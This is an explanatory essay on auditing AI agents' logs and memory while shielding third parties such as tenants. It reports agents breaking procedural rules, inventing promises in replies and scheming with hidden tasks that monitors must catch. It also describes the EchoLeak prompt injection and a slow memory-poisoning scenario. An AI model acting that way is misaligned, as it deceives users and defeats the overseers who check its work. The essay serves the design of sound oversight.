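# Auditing AI agents' logs and memory while protecting the other people recorded in them

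## What an agent's record holds, and whose data it is

An AI agent is a program that uses a large language model to carry out tasks with other software. It can arrange a meeting by opening the calendar, finding a free hour, writing to the other person and booking the room, whereas a chatbot might just suggest a time. Agents keep records of this work, partly so they can follow up on last week's emails and partly so the people responsible for them can check what they did. Those records also hold facts about people who never used the agent, such as the senders of the emails and anyone the emails mention, and whoever audits the agent reads about them too. The problem is how an auditor can find what the agent did wrong while exposing these people as little as possible.

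New America's policy brief *AI Agents and Memory* divides an agent into parts. The language model interprets and produces text. An orchestrator plans the steps and picks the tools, which are outside services such as email, calendars and databases. Credentials let the agent log in to those services, and memory carries information from one session to the next. An agent record is everything that anyone keeps about the agent's work. It consists of logs of what happened during a task and long-term memory, which is information the agent stores and reuses after the session in which it learned it.

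Suppose a property-letting office puts an agent in charge of its email and calendar. In one month the agent does 10,000 tasks. Each task's record mentions three outsiders on average, which makes 30,000 mentions of about 2,000 tenants, applicants, guarantors and plumbers. One record includes a tenant's email explaining that the rent is late because of chemotherapy. The agent breaks the office's instructions in 20 of the tasks, or one in 500. If those 20 are typical in length and content, their records contain about 60 of the 30,000 mentions. An auditor who reads everything to find them also reads about 29,940 mentions in the records of tasks that went as they should.

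### What the record contains

Details from the tenant's email can end up in most parts of the record. A log usually opens with the prompt, which contains the office's standing instructions and the request or event that started the task. The model's reasoning text comes next. In it, the model works through the problem before acting, and it may well repeat the reason for the late rent. The tool calls follow. *How Much Can Tool Calls Reveal About You?* (2026) defines a trace as an ordered list of calls $T = (c_1, \dots, c_n)$. Each call $c_i = (e_i, t_i, a_i, r_i)$ consists of the server the agent contacted, the tool's name and documentation, the arguments the agent passed, and the response, which is either a result or an error.

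When the letting agent looks up the tenant's messages, the call's arguments contain the tenant's name, and the response contains the full email, including the mention of chemotherapy and any earlier correspondence below it. Similarly, if the agent opens a tenancy agreement to check when the rent is due, the log records the guarantor's address as well as the due date.

Long-term memory adds further copies. The agent may save a short entry ("tenant in flat 12 is having chemotherapy, expect late rent") and may condense a month of correspondence into a summary. Many systems also store embeddings, which are long lists of numbers that a model computes from passages of text. Passages with similar meanings get similar lists, so a program can search by meaning. *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical arrangement. Its system imitated one of the researchers in conversation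 and drew on his old messages. It cut the messages into chunks of 500 tokens (a token is a word or part of one, on average about three quarters of an English word) and indexed them. Before each reply, it fetched the 50 chunks closest in meaning to the current chat, which put about 25,000 tokens of old messages into every prompt. A log that keeps whole prompts would copy such passages again at every reply.

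Much of what an agent keeps is not what most people would call memory. In *Always-On Agents*, a survey of 435 works, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) count as memory lists of open tasks, permissions, credentials, audit records, state that several agents share, and the conditions under which an agent acts unprompted. They also warn that a deleted record can survive in something the system derived from it. If the tenant asks the office to delete the email, a clerk may remove it from the mailbox while the log entry, the summary and the embedding all remain.

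Traces can also identify people without naming them. *Where the Evidence Lives* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that an engineer who deletes customers' names from a trace can still leave an encoded email address in a notification or a tool argument. The paper also notes that OpenTelemetry, a widely used standard for collecting logs from software, warns that captured inputs and outputs may contain personal data.

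Even one task can produce a long log. *Write Once, Check Many* (2026) used 300 logs from one test of agents, with a median length of 27,800 tokens after system prompts and hidden reasoning were removed, and 300 from a simulated telecoms help desk, with a median of 3,700. At the lower median, the letting office's 10,000 tasks would produce roughly 37 million tokens a month. A person reading 250 words a minute would need about 1,850 hours, or a working year, to read them, and more than seven working years at the higher median.

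### The parties

Five kinds of people and organisations have a stake in the record. The table places them in the letting example.

| Party | Who it is | In the letting office |
|---|---|---|
| User | The person who gives the agent its tasks | A clerk |
| Deployer | The organisation that puts the agent to work | The office |
| Provider | The company that supplies the model or agent | A technology firm |
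| Overseer | Anyone who checks the agent's conduct | The office's auditor, the provider's safety staff, an outside evaluator, a regulator or a court |
| Third party | A person in the record who is neither the user nor the organisation running the agent | The tenant, a guarantor, a plumber |

The table includes overseers because their access also exposes people's data. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) warns that rich logs can reveal workers' actions, users' content, credentials and private records to developers or auditors who do not need them. Researchers who study agents' failures know about this problem and often avoid it. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) presents a test of how well software can find the step at which a group of agents went wrong. The paper treats the inputs and outputs of each step as essential for this, but acknowledges that they may reveal private information. Its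 traces therefore come from controlled tasks without personal user data. This was a sensible precaution, but a method can do well on such traces without being tested on private information such as a tenant's medical news.

### Why third parties are a separate problem

A user who dislikes what an agent stores can change the settings or stop using it, but the tenant has no settings to change and can hardly stop writing to the landlord's office. Researchers use the term interdependent privacy for situations where one person's privacy depends on what other people choose to share. *IDP-Bench* (Hussain, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) gives contact lists, calendar entries, group photos and AI-written meeting notes as examples. It also describes a journalist who gave a chatbot other people's WhatsApp messages to help draft an article.

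OpenAI's plugin for Apple Messages, released in August 2026, lets ChatGPT search a Mac user's texts, summarise group chats and send replies. Sataua reported in *ChatGPT can now search years of your texts* (2026) that the person who installs the plugin must approve the access, but the other people in the conversations do not have to. Paul Walsh, a security specialist, told Sataua that the people he exchanges texts with "will never be notified". According to OpenAI, ChatGPT reads messages only when a request calls for them, builds no index of the history, and keeps the content on the Mac by default. If the user stores the ChatGPT conversation in the cloud, however, the message content is stored there too, and may inform ChatGPT's memories there.

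One can object that none of this is new. People have always forwarded letters and taken screenshots, and a tenant who writes to a letting office expects the office to keep the email. The objection has some force. What has changed is how much a program can search at once, and how many people may later read the result. The tenant told the office about the chemotherapy to explain a late payment, and had no reason to expect that an outside evaluator would read it while checking the office's software. (The theory of contextual integrity, which judges privacy by whether information flows according to the norms of the setting in which someone shared it, treats that difference as the heart of the matter.)

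A user cannot consent on behalf of the other people in an agent's record. New America argues that even users' own consent is becoming hollow, because one prompt can set off actions across dozens of services that the user neither authorised nor saw. The other people recorded did not even see the prompt.

One user's archive can involve thousands of other people. The archive that Wellyanto and colleagues used for their imitation system belonged to the paper's lead author. It held 434,085 messages in 4,637 conversations on six platforms from 2013 to 2024, and involved 2,949 other people who had not explicitly consented. He wrote 38.9% of the messages, and other people wrote the remaining 265,000 or so. The researchers worked under ethical review, removed names, filtered out sensitive conversations by hand and destroyed the processed data at the end, but they had no practical way to ask everyone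 for consent. Some of the friends who had confided in him had died. The researchers would like messaging platforms to notify the other party and honour a refusal, but they concede that retrospective requests cannot reach people in decade-old archives.

Hussain and colleagues used 97 short scenarios to test whether eight open models could recognise that they were handling other people's information. Six recognised more than 90% of the time that the data belonged to several people. Seven scored below 74% at identifying the other people concerned, and five scored below 77% at judging whether sharing was appropriate. The correct answer was always yes to the ownership question and always no to the sharing question, so a model could score well on either by habit, without understanding the scenario. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may do better. The low scores on identifying the people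 concerned are more informative, because a fixed answer cannot explain them and any scheme to protect third parties has to begin by finding them.

### How much chatbots and agents store

The best counts come from people who gave researchers their ChatGPT histories. In *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (2026), a language model found personal information in 428,865 of 1,242,109 user messages, or 34.5%. In *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026), which covers about 135,000 conversations, information about family or friends appeared in 12.8% of turns (one message and its reply) and health information in 11.7%. A model did this labelling too, and it agreed with human annotators on personal data 79% of the time in a small sample, so these figures are approximate. Both papers' figures cover only what users typed. An agent with access to a mailbox also takes in what other people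 wrote, so its record probably holds a larger share of third-party information.

The system mostly selects what moves from such conversations into long-term memory. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,050 memory entries from the ChatGPT accounts of 80 people, who had obtained their data under European data protection law. Only 84 entries, or 4%, followed an explicit request to remember or forget something. ChatGPT had created the other 96% unasked. The researchers identified requests by searching for words such as "remember" and "store", so they may have missed a few that users phrased differently, though hardly enough to change the finding.

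Dash and colleagues found personal data in 28% of the entries. In 7%, they found data that European law treats as especially sensitive, such as health, religion and sexual orientation. Health information was in the memories of 35% of the participants. OpenAI's stated policy was that ChatGPT should not store sensitive information unprompted. Dash and colleagues did not separate the users' own data from other people's, so the share of this memory that concerns third parties is unknown.

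### Visible memory and actual memory

Dash and colleagues could study only the entries in the exported data. In *FORGETMENOT*, Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026) tested whether agents retain more than they display. In June and July 2026 they audited the free versions of five commercial agents (ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and Replika) over 3,804 sessions. They invented two people and gave each 83 attributes in 11 categories, including health, finances, family and criminal record. They chose rare values where they could, so that an agent that repeated one had almost certainly learned it from the account rather than guessed it. They fed the attributes to the agents through ordinary chats or pasted documents, and looked for them afterwards.

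The researchers measured the gap between visible and actual memory after deleting the chat history and keeping the agent's memory. They read the memory list that the product shows its user, asked the agent in general terms what it remembered, and then asked about each attribute by name. The table gives the results for accounts that had received only ordinary chats. The first two columns of figures are shares of the 83 attributes. The last column is the share of answers to direct questions that still revealed the attribute 48 hours after the researchers had deleted both chats and memory.

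| Agent | Visible in the memory list | Recalled when asked by name | Answers revealing the attribute after full deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 39.8% | 71.1% | 26.7% |
| Gemini | 0% | 30.1% | 0.0% |
| Copilot | 0% | 34.9% | 23.8% |
| Claude | 25.3% | 25.3% | 0.6% |
| Replika | 38.6% | 48.2% | 13.4% |

On average, questions by name revealed 21.2 percentage points more of the attributes than the list showed. Gemini and Copilot displayed no entries but still recalled about a third of the attributes. Claude's list and its answers contained the same number of attributes but differed in content. All the checks combined found 31.3% of the attributes in Claude's memory, so about five that it revealed were missing from its list. By this combined measure, the five agents had stored 48.9% of the attributes on average, and their lists showed less than half of that.

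Deletion worked unevenly across the assistants. In these accounts, the share of Copilot's answers to direct questions that revealed something barely changed, from 24.8% to 23.8%. In the accounts that had received pasted documents, only 1.9% of Copilot's answers revealed anything after deletion. ChatGPT's share fell from 35.0% to 26.7%, and it still revealed a diagnosis of ulcerative colitis and an estrangement from parents, details a model would not guess by chance. Gemini and Claude revealed almost nothing after deletion, although other tests recovered a little from each. Jarin and colleagues waited 48 hours because providers say that deletion takes time to spread through their systems, but some of the remaining data may have disappeared later.

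The audit used only two invented people, and paid versions may behave differently. Because the researchers worked from outside the products, they could tell that an agent had retained a fact, but not whether it was in a hidden memory store or in the remains of a chat that the provider had not finished deleting. The attributes were designed to describe the account holder, but some, such as relatives' names and a mother's maiden name, are also facts about other people. ChatGPT retained 86% of the attributes about family.

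The visible memory list is only part of the record. If the letting office's agent resembles these products, a list with no entry about chemotherapy is no evidence that the agent has deleted that information. The auditor needs the underlying store, the chat history, and the summaries and indexes that the system made from them, and should also question the agent directly as a check. A deployer that runs its own memory store can inspect it, but one that rents the whole agent depends on the provider for access and may have only the list. Requesting the complete record may also expose more about the tenant, since the parts missing from the list are as likely as the rest to concern the tenant.

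## Deciding what the overseer needs to see

The complete record holds more about the tenant than most audit questions require, so the auditor should write the questions down before asking for any data. "Did the agent send the arrears report to anyone outside the firm?" limits the request to one kind of tool call and a few of its fields, whereas "Check the agent's emails" puts no limit on what the office hands over.

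The *Technical primer* (2026) from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) defines an AI system's monitorability as how well people can tell, from its actions, outputs and other evidence, what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. Effective monitoring can detect mistakes, attempts at unauthorised actions, and strategies that nobody approved. Because these leave different traces, *Workerville* (2026), an evaluation of agent safety, uses one monitor for information that crossed an authorisation boundary, another for high-risk operations, and a third for work that departed from what the person in charge had asked for.

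Most of what an overseer might ask about an agent record falls under one of the four questions in this table.

| Audit question | Example in the letting office | Parts of the record needed | Do identities matter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the agent break a rule? | Did it send the arrears report outside the firm? | The rule, and the tool calls with their arguments and results. Message text only if the rule concerns meaning | Rarely. A role, a domain or a consistent code is usually enough |
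| Why did an incident happen? | Why did it send one tenant's reference to another? | Everything around the incident: prompts, material the agent read, reasoning, tool calls, software versions and recent changes | Sometimes, for example if the agent confused two similar names or the office has to warn someone |
| Has someone corrupted or misused its memory? | Why does its memory hold the wrong bank account for a plumber? | Past versions of the memory, each write and read, and the source of each entry | The source of an entry matters. The person it describes often does not |
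| How common is a behaviour? | How often does it repeat health information needlessly? | A random sample of tasks, or counts that a program makes across all of them | No, but codes help to count people as well as messages |

Using the same code for a person in every record, such as "tenant 0417", lets the auditor see that two records concern one tenant without learning who it is, although the surrounding text may still identify the person.

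### Rules about destinations and rules about meaning

Suppose the office forbids the agent to email anyone outside the firm the monthly arrears report, which lists every tenant behind with the rent. To find breaches, a program needs a record of which file was attached to each email, the domain of each recipient's address (the part after the @ sign), and whether the mail system accepted the message. It can check all 10,000 tasks and return only the task numbers of suspected breaches, without anyone having to read a message.

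The domain must be the real destination's, since an office address may forward mail to an outside account. *ScopeBench* (2026) tests whether agents stay within the limits of an assignment, and its monitor works out the true destination from the arguments and outputs of the tool calls. Every finding of a breach must also cite a specific call and the clause of the rules that the call broke. If the letting office adopted that requirement, a reviewer could often confirm a breach by opening one step of a task.

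Answering "Did the agent deceive this tenant?" requires more than domains and timestamps. Suppose the tenant complains that the agent refused to return a deposit until after an inspection that had already taken place. The auditor needs the text of the agent's message, the inspection report, and the log entry showing whether the agent had opened that report before it wrote. If it had not, the false statement may have been a mistake. If it had, the reasoning text may help show whether the agent misread the report or meant to mislead. The auditor still doesn't need the email about chemotherapy unless the dispute involves it.

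*Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (2026) divides the work in much the same way. It uses exact checks where a breach shows directly in a tool's arguments, results or effects, and a language model where the request, action or content needs interpretation. A deployer can sort its own rules this way before an audit, and may be able to rewrite some of them to allow exact checks. For example, it could replace "be careful with tenants' health information", which can only be checked by reading the content, with "never attach a file from the medical folder", which can be checked from the file path. Checking the narrower rule exposes less private information, but it misses cases where an agent copies the same information into the body of an email.

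### What an incident investigation needs

An investigator who does not yet know what caused an incident cannot narrow the request so easily. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, draw on accident analysis in aviation and other safety-critical industries. They sort possible causes into system factors (how developers trained and built the agent), contextual factors (the task, tools and information it encountered) and cognitive errors (failures to notice, understand, decide or act properly). They use "cognitive" only to label visible flaws in behaviour, without assuming that agents think as people do.

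They then match these causes to records. The agent's reasoning, its responses and actions, and metadata such as timestamps can help explain all three. Users' prompts and the outside material the agent read are relevant only to contextual factors. Logs from the software around the model, and notes of recent changes to it, are relevant to system factors.

An investigator who wants to protect tenants' privacy can start with the software version, recent changes and the office's standing instructions, and open the correspondence only if these do not explain the incident, because most of what tenants wrote is in the outside material. Reasoning text is harder to place in this order, because it helps identify every kind of cause but may also repeat what a tenant wrote.

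Sometimes a third party's message is the evidence an auditor needs. In 2025, researchers found a weakness in Microsoft 365 Copilot, called EchoLeak, that let an email containing hidden instructions make the assistant reveal private data. Microsoft fixed it after the researchers reported it. It is unclear from public accounts whether Copilot mistook the hidden instructions for a legitimate request or recognised them and complied anyway. Ezell and colleagues say investigators would need the email, the intermediate prompts, the outputs and the reasoning to find out. They would also need documentation of Copilot's defences and a record of the changes to judge the repair. If an office withheld every outsider's email from its auditor, the auditor could not investigate an attack like this.

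Ezell and colleagues therefore want developers and deployers to store, by default, the complete inputs and outputs of the model and every other component. The records would include what the agent tried to do with each tool, what the tool returned, how the agent gained access, and any errors, along with timestamps, model versions and anonymised identifiers for users and sessions. Developers and deployers would keep the records for an initial period, and longer if an investigation required it or the setting was riskier, as with agents that help with financial decisions. Ezell and colleagues take as their example Anthropic's practice at the time, which was to store inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years after a detected violation of its usage policies. Some business customers have agreements under which the provider stores nothing by default, and the paper accepts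 that this may make a full investigation impossible.

An organisation can store everything and still limit who sees it. Ezell and colleagues propose that an incident report should carry a redacted log, or only its relevant, non-sensitive parts, and that investigators should get fuller logs if the case merits it. This is a sensible default, but it has two problems. First, their example of something safe to include is a tool output that reveals nothing about the user. In the letting office, where the user is the clerk, such an output could still reveal a great deal about a tenant. Second, whoever decides whether a case is serious may see only the redacted log, and if the redaction has removed the cause, the case may look minor.

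### Tracing what entered the memory

The office's agent may act on something it stored months ago, in which case the log of the current task is little help in explaining what it did. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) draws on 23 experts to list what organisations should record for reports of attacks on agents. The list overlaps with that of Ezell and colleagues but covers memory in more detail, including everything the agent reads from memory, every change to it, and the origin of any outside data the agent used. If every change to a source creates a new version, recording the version number is enough. If there are no version numbers, or if the agent itself can write to the memory, Pustozerova and colleagues want the content recorded in full. Agents with long-term memory usually write to it, so this could mean keeping a lot of copies.

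An overseer most clearly needs past versions when an attacker works slowly. For example, an email on 10 January might lead the letting agent to save a false bank account for a plumber. Later messages make the entry look routine, and in August the agent pays an invoice into that account. If the office deletes its logs after six months, the minimum period under the EU's AI Act, the January log disappears in July. The false entry is still in the memory, but the record of its source is gone. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that the six-month minimum may run out before anyone recognises a compromise planted in small steps like these. They add that the Act's logging provisions do not specify fields for memory writes or tool calls, so an office could keep logs for the full period and still lack the record it needs.

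Keeping past versions reduces privacy because it leaves more copies behind when the office deletes an entry at a tenant's request. As a compromise, the office could delete the text on the normal schedule but keep a short note of each write for longer, with the time, the entry number, and the message and account the entry came from. In August, the auditor could use that note to find the January email, provided it was still in the mailbox. Because the note would not include the entry's text, the auditor could use it to investigate where an entry came from but not whether the agent had recorded the message accurately.

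An auditor can detect misuse of memory from the record of what the agent reads. For example, the agent might fetch the chemotherapy entry while writing a reference for the tenant's next landlord. That is the wrong purpose for the entry, even though nobody has tampered with it. The auditor can spot this from the type of task and a label such as "health" on the entry, without seeing the diagnosis.

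Pustozerova and colleagues also separate the evidence an organisation should log from the information it should disclose. They point out that an attacker might cause an incident so that the resulting report will expose confidential information. They suggest that standardised reports replace narrative with categories broad enough to each contain many incidents. This protects the people involved when reports are published, but an investigator working on one case would still need the detail.

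### Estimating how common a behaviour is

Complaints and incident reports cannot show how often something happens, because they include only the cases that someone noticed. A program can count the behaviour across all tasks if a log field records it. If only a reader can recognise it, the auditor needs a random sample, which must be large if the behaviour is rare. The letting agent breaks instructions in 20 of its 10,000 tasks. A random sample of 500 tasks would contain one such case on average, but 36% of samples that size would contain none. With a sample of 1,500, the chance of finding none falls to 4%, and the auditor would read about 4,500 mentions of third parties instead of the 30,000 in all the tasks.

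A sample with no breaches doesn't prove that the agent commits none. As a rule of thumb, if $n$ randomly chosen tasks contain no breach, the auditor can be 95% confident only that the true breach rate is below about $3/n$. For 1,500 tasks, that limit is one in 500, which is the letting agent's actual rate.

Random samples also let an auditor find faults that nobody thought to list, which addresses the main objection to writing the questions first. A reviewer can read a small part of the sample without a checklist and add any new kind of fault to the list. This exposes some tenants whose tasks went well, so the office should fix the size of that part in advance.

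### Whether the record exists

An overseer can't answer questions from an agent's logs if the agent's tools never recorded the relevant information. Many agents connect to tools and data through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard that spares each supplier from building its own connections. Duraphe (2026), in *The accountability gap in the standard powering enterprise AI agents*, says a recent release of MCP lets companies centrally control which agents can access which systems. But the protocol has no built-in standards for tracing and logging, and Duraphe argues that this leaves gaps in accountability and compliance.

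In the letting office, the email, calendar and accounts systems might connect through MCP and still keep different logs. The office could prove that the agent had permission to open the accounts but not show what it did there or on whose instructions. It should therefore specify the log fields before the agent starts work. Pustozerova and colleagues' list is a good basis, since it covers the exact tool, the arguments and response, the identity under which the agent acted, and the chain of people or agents that passed the task on. The last two matter because a clerk's request and another program's request can produce identical tool calls.

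### What a narrower view misses

Several recent experiments have measured how much detection worsens when a monitor sees less. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) built a simulated customer-support desk and planted single faults in copies of correct runs, so that each faulty run could be compared with the correct one. Four of the six types of fault, such as refunding the right amount without the required eligibility check, left the final reply to the customer unchanged.

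A small open model given only the customer's request and the reply could not distinguish runs with these faults from clean ones. It flagged between 34% and 76% of the faults, depending on the type, but it flagged the matching clean runs just as often. When the same model was given every step and instructions to check each one, it flagged all 200 of these faults and none of the 100 clean runs.

The model's instructions also affected what it caught. When it saw every step but was told to judge only the reply, the gap between the share of faults it flagged and the share of clean twins it flagged fell from 100 percentage points to 69. Mohammadi also added one of four invented promises to some replies, such as a claim to have cancelled a subscription. Even with the full view, the step-checking model caught one of the four sentences every time but the other three only once in 42 attempts. More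 access would not have helped, because the model already had the evidence and did not compare the reply with it.

Planted faults may also differ from natural ones. Mohammadi had a model run the desk for 60 tasks, and an automatic checker failed 13 of the runs, all of which had stopped too early. The monitor given only the replies flagged 11 of those 13, while the step-checking monitor flagged only 6. The reply-only monitor also flagged 18 of the 47 runs that the checker had passed, and the step-checking monitor flagged 4. Some of those flags may have been right, because the checker could not detect two of the six fault types.

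False alarms also reduce privacy, since each one may lead a reviewer to open a record. A monitor that raises no false alarms in 100 clean runs could still have a true false-alarm rate of up to 3.6%. At that rate, the letting office would have 360 false alarms a month alongside the 20 real breaches. Further automated checks before a person looks can reduce the number of records that people open. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes such checks for the company's internal traffic.

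Other tests also showed that final replies are not enough to judge an agent by. In *Willful Disobedience* (2026), runs with perfect outcome scores still broke procedural rules, for instance by skipping a required calculator and doing the sums in the text. *BLINDSPOT* (2026) compared several ways of labelling long agent tasks. Labelling from final replies alone missed 22% of the unsafe completions, using a model that read for meaning missed 11%, and combining that model with exact checks on actions missed 3%. *BLINDSPOT* measured these misses against labels from its own full procedure, which used the same kinds of evidence as the combined method, so the comparison favours that method.

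More text does not always help, however. In *Claw-Eval* (2026), a monitor read full transcripts with every tool call, along with the grading program's source code. It missed 12 of the 27 safety breaches that the researchers found by matching exact fields in the tool calls. When they added the complete audit logs, the monitor missed the same 12 and raised two more false alarms. The 44% miss rate is imprecise because there were only 27 breaches, but the result supports a field check for the arrears report. Giving a monitor the tenants' emails as well would expose more people and might not find any more breaches.

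The evidence on reasoning text is more limited. *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents* (2026) compared monitors that saw only actions with monitors that also saw reasoning. Seeing the reasoning improved detection when an agent wrote openly about a hidden task that its tool calls did not reveal. The researchers still used actions alone in their main setting, because reasoning text may be unavailable or may not reflect what drove the agent. In *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models*, Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang (2026) found that in three of eight tasks, monitoring through actions became much less effective when models did more internal processing for each word, while monitoring through reasoning worked about as well as before. They studied small models that answer questions, so their results may not carry over to agents.

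According to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), monitors that see only actions miss more with recent models than with earlier ones. That strengthens the case for access to reasoning, but reasoning may become less informative as well. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) concludes, from two indirect measures, that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they grow more capable. The letting office's auditor has good grounds to request the reasoning behind the message about the deposit, because the actions leave the agent's purpose unclear. For the arrears report, the auditor can answer the question from the recipient's domain without seeing the reasoning.

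## Judging an audit by the norms under which the information was shared

Even when an auditor needs a tenant's email to answer a question about the agent, it may be wrong for the office to hand it over. Contextual integrity offers a way to decide. Helen Nissenbaum proposed the theory in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004) to explain what is wrong with watching people in public. Older theories did not easily account for street cameras and loyalty cards, because the people concerned were in plain view or had given the information away themselves. Nissenbaum built on the political philosopher Michael Walzer's argument that each sphere of life distributes its goods by its own rules. She held that the rules for sharing information also depend on the setting, so a patient who tells a doctor something has not agreed to share it with everyone.

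Nissenbaum developed the theory in *Privacy in Context* (2010). Internet2, an American university networking consortium, has put long extracts online. She rejects the idea that information shared with one person is "up for grabs" for everyone else. That idea would make an audit of agent records very easy to justify, since someone chose to send nearly everything in the letting office's mailbox.

### The five parameters of a flow

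The theory describes any flow of information by five parameters. Nissenbaum (2015), in *Respecting Context to Protect Privacy*, illustrates them with a person who applies for a mortgage and lets the bank see a credit report:

- The subject is the person the information is about, here the applicant.
- The sender is the credit bureau.
- The recipient is the bank.
- The information type is the set of fields in a credit report.
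- The transmission principle is the condition under which the information passes, here the applicant's signed waiver.

A norm specifies which combinations of the five parameters are acceptable in a given setting. Changing one parameter can make a flow unacceptable even if the other four stay the same. For example, the waiver that allows the bank to receive the report does not allow the applicant's employer to receive it.

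Nissenbaum argues that no parameter can replace the others. A rule that protects only "sensitive" information leaves out who receives it, and a rule that gives people control over their information covers only one transmission principle. Others include "in confidence", "as required by law", "bought" and "reciprocal". An audit of an agent usually has to rely on a principle other than the subject's consent, because nobody has asked people like the tenant for it.

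In Nissenbaum's theory, a "context" is a sphere of social life such as health care, education or family life, with its own roles, purposes and values. Companies that commented on American privacy policy in the early 2010s often used the word to mean a technology, an industry or a firm's business model. Nissenbaum objects that this would let a firm set the norms by describing its own business. The tenant's email belongs to the sphere of renting a home, and the office's purchase of an agent doesn't move it to a sphere called "AI services".

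### Settled norms, and when a new flow may override them

To judge a new practice, an analyst describes its information flows, identifies the setting, and compares the five parameters with the setting's existing norms. *Privacy in Context* initially treats any departure from a settled norm as a violation. It favors settled norms because people have usually worked them out over time to suit the setting's purposes.

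The presumption can be overcome if the new flow serves those purposes better. For example, doctors normally keep patients' information confidential, but they must report certain diseases to public health officials. Nissenbaum accepts this exception because it supports the aims of health care, rather than treating it simply as a sacrifice of patients' interests for other people's.

Her 2015 paper divides this evaluation into three layers: what the affected parties gain and lose, general moral and political values such as fairness and autonomy, and the purposes and values of the particular setting. With medical records, a patient's embarrassment belongs in the first layer. If loose access rules make people avoid diagnosis, the harm belongs in the third layer, because they and others suffer and health care serves its purpose less well.

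The same argument applies to renting. A tenant who explains a late payment helps the office treat it as a temporary problem rather than a refusal to pay. If tenants learn that strangers read such explanations, some will stop giving them, and the office will make worse decisions about arrears. But an agent that sends one tenant's reference to another also damages trust in the office, and somebody has to read part of the record to catch the disclosure. An audit can therefore serve or undermine the purposes of the setting, depending on how much it exposes and to whom.

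### Writing a norm in logic

Barth, Datta and colleagues, including Nissenbaum, expressed part of the theory in formal logic in *Privacy and Contextual Integrity* (2006). Their logic has positive norms, which permit a flow of information if certain conditions hold, and negative norms, which forbid a flow unless certain conditions hold. A message complies if at least one positive norm permits it and it breaks no negative norm. The conditions can refer to past events, such as an earlier consent, and to future ones, such as a duty to notify someone. Barth and colleagues showed that this logic could express privacy provisions from American laws on health records, children's data and financial services.

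Suppose the letting office decides that an outside evaluator may receive health information about a tenant only if the office has approved that disclosure and the evaluator never passes the information on. Let $s$ be the sender, $r$ the recipient, $q$ the subject and $t$ the type of information. In simplified notation, the negative norm is:

$$
\begin{aligned}
&\text{office}(s) \land \text{evaluator}(r) \land \text{tenant}(q) \land t \in \text{health} \\
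&\quad \rightarrow \ \text{Once}\big(\text{approved}(s,r,q,t)\big) \land \text{Always}\big(\neg\,\text{forwards}(r,q,t)\big)
\end{aligned}
$$

The left side identifies the flows the norm covers. On the right, "Once" means the approval happened at some earlier time, and "Always" means the condition holds from now on. The symbol $\land$ means "and", and $\neg$ means "not".

A program can check for the approval before it releases the record, but it can't check whether the evaluator will later forward the information. The office needs other ways to enforce that half of the norm, such as a contract or a viewing system that doesn't let the evaluator keep copies.

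*Privacy Conductor* (Thornton, Pritom and colleagues, 2026) points out that the norm is an input to the framework of Barth and colleagues. The logic can determine whether a disclosure obeys the rule about evaluators, but someone has to decide whether the rule is right.

### Following the chemotherapy email

The email goes through three flows before any overseer sees it, and then reaches up to four kinds of overseer. The table applies the theory to each flow, and the tenant is always the subject. The verdicts are judgements about this invented office, and another analyst could dispute some of them.

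| Sender and recipient | Information | Transmission principle | Verdict | What would change the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tenant to office | The late rent and its cause | In confidence, to explain the delay | Acceptable | The office uses the diagnosis to decide whether to renew the tenancy |
| Office to agent | The full email | Only to deal with the rent | Acceptable | The provider keeps the email or trains a model on it |
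| Agent to log | The email, and reasoning and tool calls that repeat it | Kept for a fixed time to check the agent's work | Acceptable | The office keeps the log indefinitely or opens it to all staff |
| Log to the office's auditor | The steps that bear on a written audit question | Only to check the agent | Acceptable | The auditor reads everything, or also decides on tenancies |
| Log to the provider's safety reviewer | The full record | Under the provider's general terms | Not acceptable | The office redacts the health details, limits the request to one incident and bars other uses |
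| Log to an outside evaluator | The full record | Under a contract with the office | Not acceptable | The evaluator sees only redacted records, keeps no copies and passes nothing on |
| Log to a regulator | Records relevant to an investigation | As required by law | Acceptable | The regulator asks for everything without a stated purpose, or passes it to another agency |

The tenant emailed the office to explain a late payment and would expect the people who handle rent to read the email. If the office gives the email to an agent to do the same task, the purpose doesn't change, though whether software counts as a recipient is a separate question. But if the agent's provider stores a copy that its staff can open, the email has new human recipients the tenant didn't know about.

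Logging creates a lasting copy that other people could read later, even though no one new sees the information when it is logged. Setting a fixed deletion date and limiting access to a short list of people keeps logging close to the ordinary filing of letters.

The office's auditor works for the organisation that the tenant wrote to, and tenants can reasonably expect an office to check how it handles their correspondence. But checking the agent is a different purpose from collecting the rent, so whether the audit respects tenants' expectations depends largely on the purpose limit. If the auditor also decides whose tenancy to renew, the office can't credibly promise that the diagnosis won't affect those decisions.

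The provider's safety reviewer works for another company and has no role in the tenant's housing. Sharing the record with the reviewer changes both the recipient and the purpose of the information, so the analyst flags it under the theory and then turns to the three layers. The provider gains information that could make its agent safer, and future tenants may benefit, but this tenant is exposed and gets little in return. The tenant also has no say in the provider's terms. As for the purposes of renting, the reviewer can usually find out why an agent misread an instruction without learning why someone was ill. The analyst therefore rejects sharing the full record but accepts sharing a redacted record of one incident.

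An attack like EchoLeak is an exception, because the reviewer may need the exact text of the email with the hidden instructions. The health details could still be removed before the review, unless the attacker hid the instructions among them.

Sharing the records with an outside evaluator, such as a research group the office has hired to test the agent, raises the same concerns about purpose. Because the evaluator is independent of the office, it has less reason to overlook faults, but it also has no relationship with the tenant. Banning copies and onward use makes the information flow more like a supervised inspection. For a regulator, legal compulsion can replace consent as the transmission principle, but it justifies access only to the records the investigation needs.

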